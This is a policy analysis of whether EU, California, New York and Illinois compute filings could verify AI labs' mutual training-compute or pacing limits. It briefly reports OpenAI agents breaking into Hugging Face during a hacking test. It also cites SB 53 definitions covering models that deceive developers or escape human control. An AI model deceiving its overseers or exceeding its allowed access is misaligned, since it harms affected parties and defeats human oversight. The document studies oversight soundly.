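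Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The Commission thus has express permission to disclose something it may have learned from a confidential notice. American officials have no equivalent permission for the compute reports that the Commerce Department collected.

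Such a list would be weak evidence of compliance. If developers had promised to stay under 10^25 operations, the appearance of a rival's model would suggest a breach and its absence would be mildly reassuring, but neither would be conclusive. The list can include a model below 10^25 if the Commission designated it. A model above 10^25 may be missing because its developer persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk, because the developer kept it out of Europe, or because the Commission withheld the name to protect a secret.

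Frontier developers would also have little use for a certificate at that level. A company with 100,000 chips passes 10^25 operations in under three days, and Anthropic's statement in December compared its models with 10^26. A list naming every leading model would not show which had passed 10^26.

The Commission's published list of models would be more useful for checking a temporary halt. If developers promised not to start training any new model above 10^25 floating-point operations for six months, a new entry from one of them would give the others a reason to ask questions. They would need to know how quickly the Commission updates the list, and Article 52(6) sets no deadline. The Commission might also hesitate to name a model still in training, because that would reveal a company's plans.

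It is not clear whether the Commission has published the list. In May 2026 its overview page on these obligations directed companies to the guidelines, a template for summarising training data and a code of practice, but not to any list of models. The Commission has also been reluctant to name companies in its enforcement work.

### Whether the Commission can check a figure

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the penalties apply to companies that ignore a request for information or give a misleading answer.

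The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, first used its powers in late August, when it sent developers requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to assess risks, report incidents and secure their models.

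Accounts differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes one set of questions about safety and security, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission did not name the companies. None of the three accounts mentions a question about training compute.

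The Commission can request a developer's technical documentation, which covers computing resources, along with the calculation behind a notified figure. It could then ask the developer to estimate the total by both methods in its guidelines and explain any large difference. A developer that contests its classification may already have given officials some of the information they need, because the Commission strongly advises it to submit the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples.

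Still, the company would supply the inputs to both calculations. In the example above, 100,000 chips running at 40% of their peak speed for 20 days perform 6.8 × 10^25 operations. At 60% they perform 1.03 × 10^26, which would break a limit of 10^26. The evidence for which percentage is correct is in the company's own logs.

Testing the model would not settle the question either, because an evaluation shows what a model can do but not how many operations went into training it. If the Commission obtained the weights, it could count the parameters, but the count alone would not reveal the training compute. A model with a trillion parameters would take about 6.8 × 10^25 operations to train on 11.4 trillion tokens and about 1.02 × 10^26 on 17 trillion, and the file of weights would be the same size in both cases.

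An inspector could learn more by examining the logs and the machines. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people that applies to AI systems, the products that a developer builds on its own model, but it mentions no such power for the models themselves. In this respect the Commission seems to have less power than the American government has under the Defense Production Act.

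The Commission also has few people for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel, which an employee who knew that a notice was false could use to report it.

According to the guidelines, developers that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they comply. By July 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, but Meta had not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

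For now, a certificate from the Commission would rest on a company's own estimate, records that officials could examine and the threat of a large fine. Rivals who thought a competitor might falsify its training logs would want more assurance.

### Fitting a promise to the filing

Developers could make these filings more useful by defining their promise in the Commission's terms. Each could agree to keep every model's cumulative training compute, counted under the 2025 guidelines, below 10^26, and to keep its reported estimate no higher than 7.7 × 10^25 to allow for the 30% margin. They would also have to agree on steps the Act does not clearly require, such as sending a new figure whenever an estimate rises and notifying the Commission of models they never offer in Europe. It is doubtful whether the Act's fines would apply to a false statement in a notice the Act did not require.

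As in the United States, it would help if companies consented in advance to the release of either answer. A company can waive protection for its own business secrets, but it cannot waive the public interest in security or in the integrity of an investigation.

A company could also, on its own, give a copy of its notice to an auditor that its rivals trust. The auditor would tell the rivals only whether the reported compute was below the limit. The copy would be more credible than a private letter because the company would have told a regulator the same thing under threat of a fine. The auditor would need to confirm that the copy matched the original, and the simplest way would be for the Commission to verify it with the company's consent.

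The Act does not require the Commission to help. A developer that truthfully notified 3 × 10^26 operations would have broken its promise to its rivals but complied with the law, so the Act would give the Commission no reason to take action against it. Officials might also be wary of assisting an agreement among competitors to hold back development, since the Commission enforces EU competition law.

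## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, uses training compute to determine which developers must file safety reports. These reports cover risks, releases and accidents, but the law does not require the compute figure that developers send to the European Commission. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, traces SB 53's approach to that document. Under this approach, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The legislature later dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030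 and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

### How compute decides who must report

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (improvement by trial and error) or other material change by the developer. A developer therefore cannot count pretraining and later improvement as separate runs, which the federal draft of 2024 might have allowed.

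The definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data are private. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and its private synthetic data took another 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method, but the developer could argue that the model was below California's threshold of 10^26. Rivals that promised to respect a limit of 10^26 operations would have to agree on which counting method to use.

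A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model and intends to use that much compute. The law therefore covers a run from its first day, but it does not require the company to tell the state that the run has begun.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations without having to file regular reports with the state. Established laboratories might fear such a rival most.

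### Public documents and confidential filings

SB 53 requires four main kinds of document. Developers publish two on their websites and send two to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. The documents concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

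| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publication of material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
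| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

No provision requires any of these documents to state how much compute the developer used to train a model. A transparency report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and ways to find and contact the developer. An incident report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not prescribe the contents of the internal-use summary, so a developer could choose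 to include a compute figure.

A rival can infer little about a model's training compute from a transparency report. The law requires one only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers may publish the same information in a system card, the long document on abilities and risks that often accompanies a new model. They need not say whether the law required them to publish it. A developer could therefore publish a system card for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or for one trained with 5 × 10^26. A model that its developer never releases does not need a transparency report.

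An authority could learn more from the internal-use summaries, because they cover models that a laboratory keeps for itself, which the EU's AI Act may miss. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of these models. Amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries. A state office may therefore know that a laboratory has a powerful in-house model, but not necessarily its size, and rivals learn neither fact.

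The office also has few ways to check what it receives. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and the law itself gives it no power to inspect premises or demand training logs. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that files nothing or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, and could seek the company's records in the lawsuit.

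Breaking a compute limit would not by itself require an incident report either, even if a developer trained a model ten times larger than it had promised. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which involve actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

### What officials may pass on

California's Public Records Act lets anyone request state records, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use, and employees' reports of safety problems. The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A developer that requested such a document about a rival would therefore probably be refused.

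Like its federal counterpart, the exemption does not by itself forbid officials to disclose information. SB 53 separately limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, so an officer who told a competitor what such a report said would probably violate that limit. The act contains no criminal penalty like the one in the federal Trade Secrets Act, though other state laws on trade secrets may bind officials.

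The law does let the office and the Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, and its list of recipients does not include other developers.

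California's own files may also become incomplete. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then comply with the federal rule instead, even if it does not require reports to California.

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets. A developer could read that four incidents had occurred across the industry and recognise one as its own, but it would not know which competitors had the others or learn anything about their training runs.

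### Writing a limit into a safety framework

SB 53 could support a shared promise without confidential filings, because it requires each large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. For example, three rivals could each commit in their frameworks not to train a model with more than 5 × 10^26 operations before a certain date. The framework has to describe how a developer reduces catastrophic risk, so a limit adopted for that purpose would probably belong there. A developer that exceeded the limit would then break state law as well as its promise to its rivals.

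The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Each developer could announce every quarter that it had kept to the limit, and could be penalized for lying. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents could report a breach to the Attorney General, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. If the Attorney General publicly sued a company, rivals would learn that the state believed it had broken its promise, but the absence of a lawsuit would prove little.

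The weakness is that a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with 500,000 chips, each sustaining the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, would reach 5 × 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If it deleted the limit from its framework on 1 March and began training that day, it could finish on 30 March and publish the change on 31 March. Rivals could reduce this danger by writing a notice period into the limit itself, such as a clause that delays any change by 90 days.

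The penalty is small compared with the gain. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $700 million, while the largest fine for a single violation is $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so a betrayed rival could not. A developer could also defend a false statement by arguing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

This approach works best for limits above 10^26 operations, because a company that had never trained a frontier model would have no legal duty to adopt a framework, and breaking one it adopted voluntarily would not violate SB 53.

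### The future of the 10^26 line

The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds, how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether anyone other than the developer could verify whether it does. The legislature would have to adopt any change. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation.

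In comments on a 2025 draft of the expert group's report, LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that every threshold eventually becomes obsolete, so a law should make its definitions quick and easy to update. It still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because it thought compute was the best basis for a clear, measurable and verifiable threshold that correlates with risk.

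However, only someone who can see the training records can verify compute, and outsiders cannot see them. If the department takes the external-verification criterion seriously, it could recommend either a measure that outsiders can see, such as revenue, or a duty to report compute to a body able to check it. Only the reporting duty would help rivals who had promised to limit compute.

The choice of threshold also affects which companies file at all. Ziosi and her co-authors treat which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26, which suggests that capable models can already be under the threshold.

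### The November 2026 proposals

In September 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of an emergency "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Government Operations Agency responded in November with recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

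The agency proposed that the state set minimum safety standards, which each company now sets for itself. Independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

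Accounts differ on how many companies the standards would bind. The governor's announcement refers to all AI companies, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main recommendations, which do not include changing the 10^26 threshold. If the standards applied to every developer, the state would rely less on that threshold to decide whom to regulate, but it would still need compute totals to certify a compute limit.

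One proposal would require developers to tell California how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports the plan, developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share.

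The share of computing used for training does not by itself reveal the size of a run, but officials could calculate an upper bound if the filing also gave the company's total capacity. In a 90-day quarter, 100,000 chips at the earlier rate perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If a company used 32% of these for training, the total would be just under 10^26, so no run that began and ended within the quarter could have passed that limit. A run that continued into the next quarter at the same rate could reach almost 2 × 10^26, so officials would have to add the training totals from both filings or ask about individual runs.

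The proposed filing would better suit a promise by developers to spend no more than 20% of their compute on AI systems doing AI research, because each quarterly report would contain the number that their rivals cared about. But this cap would not limit the total compute spent on such research. A company with 100,000 chips could devote 20,000 to it, and after doubling its stock it could devote 40,000 without breaking the promise.

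Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies cannot escape the definition by relabelling their work. One company might classify an AI agent's repairs to faulty training code as software maintenance, while its competitors counted the same work as research. Without a common definition, two honest companies could report very different shares for the same activity.

Unlike the European Commission, California would have its own reason to check the figures if it imposed a legal cap, because it would have to find out whether companies were obeying the cap. Wiblin adds that companies would have to prove their compliance, and that a court could require this proof before allowing further development.

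Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. A two-thirds majority in both houses could make it effective at once, and a law passed in a special session could take effect about three months after the session ended. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra's response to the report did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement. Companies might also challenge the law in court as a restriction on speech or as an attempt to regulate conduct outside California.

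### Verifiers and auditors

California has begun to organise the people who might check developers' claims. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to implement two newly signed laws faster. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

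These laws suggest a different role for the state in mutual assurance, in which it vouches for auditors who in turn vouch for developers. Three rivals could show their training records to a registered auditor, much as they might give a trusted auditor copies of their EU notices, and the secrecy of the state's own filings would not prevent this. But AB 1405 concerns compliance with state law, so its registration standards might not cover an audit of a purely private promise. They would fit better if the developers had written the limit into their SB 53 frameworks, which they are legally required to follow.

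The companies would probably still pay the auditor. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, and that it license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. A competitor would find an auditor chosen by the state more convincing than one hired by the developer being audited.

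Under the same proposals, licensed verifiers would give state regulators their findings without redactions. California could then compare each company's own account with an outside assessment, which neither SB 53 nor the federal survey of 2024 provided for. The assessment would cover the state's safety standards, so it would include a compute total only if those standards required one. Wiblin also cautions that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

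### New York and Illinois

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared California's law with the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in 2025. That version covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, required them to report incidents within 72 hours, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Mondaq reported in April that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

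The original spending test shows why a regulator needs to know the number of operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations at the rate used above. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy 1.44 × 10^26. An official who knew only that a developer had spent $100 million could not tell whether its model had exceeded 10^26 operations.

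Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53. If auditors have to check whether a developer followed its published safety framework, they would also check any compute limit in that framework, and they would examine evidence instead of relying on the developer's statement. But a developer could complete a dozen 29-day runs between audits, so the audits would deter cheating mainly through the risk of later exposure.

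There is little sign that New York or Illinois will hold compute totals. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Combining the states' files would not produce the totals, and California may not be able to share its reports with the other two states, because the "appropriate state agencies" in SB 53 may mean only California's own.

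The three laws reach American laboratories better than foreign ones. Wiblin argues that the leading companies could not move their researchers out of California within months, and that state law can, within limits, cover companies that only do business there. SB 53 has no exception for foreign developers. But a Chinese laboratory that trained on its own machines in China and sold nothing in these states would have little reason to file, and the states could do little to make it do so.

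### The sponsors' request to developers

On 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to organise a slowdown by immediately establishing a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently. The five signatories, all sponsors of these laws, were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress.

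They said coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They did not see the framework as a substitute for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

The statement does not propose that state agencies use the confidential filings they receive to verify the framework. This is only weak evidence that the sponsors thought the filings inadequate, since the statement is barely a page long and "third parties" could include a public agency. But the omission fits the text of the laws. A regulator without compute totals could do little to check a pacing agreement, and the legislators who decided what developers must file were well placed to know that.

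At least one leading developer also wants governments to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among laboratories with government measures that "facilitate monitoring and coordination", and promises more specific proposals on pacing. A state could provide some of that help without a new compute-reporting law. If developers gave their records to an independent verifier, California could license the verifier, and the Attorney General could enforce any limit that developers had written into their frameworks. The verifier would have to get the compute figures from the companies by contract, because the state does not have them.

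## What the compute figure leaves out

A verifier with compute totals from every developer would still have to work out what they showed about the pace of AI development. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, argued on 4 December 2026 that they show less than regulators expect. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. IT之家 reports that these models include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which determine how much a model learns from each operation. He thought progress might accelerate as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

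### Anthropic's disclosure and its limits

McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this had a competitive downside but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. But rivals could not rely on his statement as they would on a compliance certificate, because it gave no figure for any single model and no counting method, and no outside body had confirmed it.

A claim about "most" models also leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that rivals care about most. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a blog post that uses models' answers about dated events to infer when their training data ends, says that laboratories often distil one finished model into several smaller ones. It also speculates that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards came from a single training run. If a laboratory trained a parent model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distilled it into three smaller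 models with 5 × 10^25 each, it could truthfully say that most of its models (three of four) were below 10^26, although the four together took 4.5 × 10^26.

Outsiders had guessed higher. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimated that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was trained with about 10^27 operations. The commenter reasoned that 300 megawatts could power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together perform up to 4 × 10^20 operations a second. Running them for three months at 40% of that speed gives roughly 1.3 × 10^27 operations. This estimate is compatible with McCandlish's statement, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions.

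The commenter's calculation assumes that the chips work with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for the speed listed in the European Commission's guidelines. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two. Rivals who agree on a limit in FLOP also need to agree on numerical precision.

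Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in 2025. It told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage that the software developer Willison reproduced. That cost makes the claim plausible, since $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but most of its 2026 releases fell below the line.

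### A threshold of 10^25

McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. He thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because it believes that it trains more efficiently and would have more models newly covered by the rules. That extra burden would make Anthropic's proposal more credible, but the company cannot see its rivals' figures and is guessing about their efficiency.

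He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in July. This example is hard to assess for the same reason, since it depends on how much compute OpenAI used.

With a lower threshold, officials would learn about more training runs, but a report stating only that a run had passed 10^25 would no longer show whether it had stayed under 10^26. Legislators who adopted Anthropic's threshold would need either to require developers to report each run's total compute or to keep both thresholds.

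### Why capabilities can advance while compute stands still

Developers would limit compute to slow the rate at which their rivals' models become more capable, but that rate also depends on algorithms. Suppose better methods tripled what a developer could get from each operation every year (an invented rate). After two years, a company that never exceeded 10^26 operations could train a model that would previously have taken 9 × 10^26, without breaking its promise. At that rate, cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress.

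*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, with larger training runs and spending on data contributing the rest. If the share is 70%, developers who froze training compute and data spending would still advance at 70% of their old pace. If AI assistance then doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, they would advance 1.4 times as fast as before the freeze.

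METR has produced the most direct evidence of this kind of acceleration. It spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

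Anthropic's training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much to progress as it always had. But a rival who watched only that growth could have missed the change in the year Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled.

In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models. METR saw internal figures that Todd did not, and its evidence also counts against this alternative explanation. However, METR cautioned that the index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison.

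A model can also improve a great deal after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made this point when he argued against using pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, as an industry speed limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

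| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. The gap is smaller among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

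This evidence bears less directly on compute limits. Operations used in reinforcement learning count towards the total under both the EU and California rules, so a developer cannot avoid a compute limit just by moving work to that stage. Kaplan's comparison does not include the compute behind each model, so we cannot tell from it whether o3's gains took a little compute or a lot.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, whose proposal Kaplan was answering, thinks pretraining is the better guide because reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a well-pretrained model already has. He reported that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI's figures support both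 men. Pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training, but it improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Thezvi also quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who was unsure that loss was the right measure for pacing but called it "directionally much better than just compute" because gains in compute efficiency seemed to be a very large part of the acceleration.

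**Small experiments.** A limit on the size of each training run still lets a developer do as many smaller runs as its chips allow. At the rate assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for 3,100 experiments of 10^23 operations each. None would come near a legal threshold, but researchers could learn from them how to make the next large run far more effective.

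**AI systems doing research.** A training compute total leaves out the operations a finished model uses when it writes code or plans experiments for its developer. METR found that Anthropic's staff used their models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The most capable of these models were unreleased. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest one made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and individual speed does not translate directly into company-wide progress.

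Under a rule it has adopted, Anthropic waits 14 days after it finishes training a model before using the model to speed up further development, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026). Amodei has asked for laws with similar limits, including mandatory pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI. Checking whether a company kept the 14-day rule requires the dates when training ended and when the company first used the model in research, and a compute total includes neither date.

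### The case for counting compute anyway

Compute is still easier to track than better algorithms, because it depends on physical objects that someone has to manufacture, buy, house and supply with electricity. An improved training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a short piece of code. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI chips had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026. According to its *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5 times a year from 2024. Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual developers more tentative, so outsiders can estimate the world's stock of chips more reliably than any one company's use of them.

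Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers test ideas by training models. McCandlish himself called compute an important foundation for AI research. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute. Scale AI, which supplies training data and services to AI developers, said in February that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Its head of product for these services told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that the method requires much more compute than earlier ones, though he was describing a product his company sells.

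How much a compute limit would slow progress depends on whether AI systems can replace experiments with better ideas. The futurist Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, gains from AI assistance will fade unless developers keep adding other inputs, and a limit on compute would hold them back. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of suitable training data could also slow progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that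 Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

If experiments do remain essential, a limit should cover all the compute a company uses for research, including the many runs below any threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* makes this argument. It considers six-month pauses on training runs unattractive by themselves and proposes a hard cap on total research and development (R&D) compute to slow the discovery of better algorithms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August that the government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models instead of developing new ones. Enforcing either rule would require knowing how each company divides its chips between research and other uses.

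### Dean and Larsen's compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) describes a method in which each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour). The entry for each job would record the type of chip, the time, the number of hours and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of job | What else the log records |
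|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner, the code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Running models for customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training |
| Running models inside the company | The account, the model, the amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
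| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs it watches |

The log would also keep transcripts of what models read and wrote, unless a customer has arranged for the company not to store them. To track research done by AI systems, the log links related jobs. If an agent starts an experiment, both entries show the connection, so an auditor can trace the experiment back to the model that launched it. Dean and Larsen think the same log could verify a delay before internal use. For Anthropic's 14-day rule, an auditor would look for research jobs that used the new model during the waiting period.

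The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define the boundary crisply and that there are many edge cases. They think its exact position matters little, as long as the work classed as non-capabilities cannot add much to capabilities. The company would also estimate its idle compute, such as spare machines and racks that it has not yet switched on.

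They illustrate the result with two invented disclosures. Capabilities research takes 66% of the company's compute in the unpaced disclosure and 20% in the paced one, where serving customers takes 51%. A more detailed breakdown of an unpaced company gives 64% to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% each to safeguards against misuse and to other research, and 7% to idle machines. The remaining 2% serves customers but produces data that the company later trains on, which probably explains the difference between 64% and 66%.

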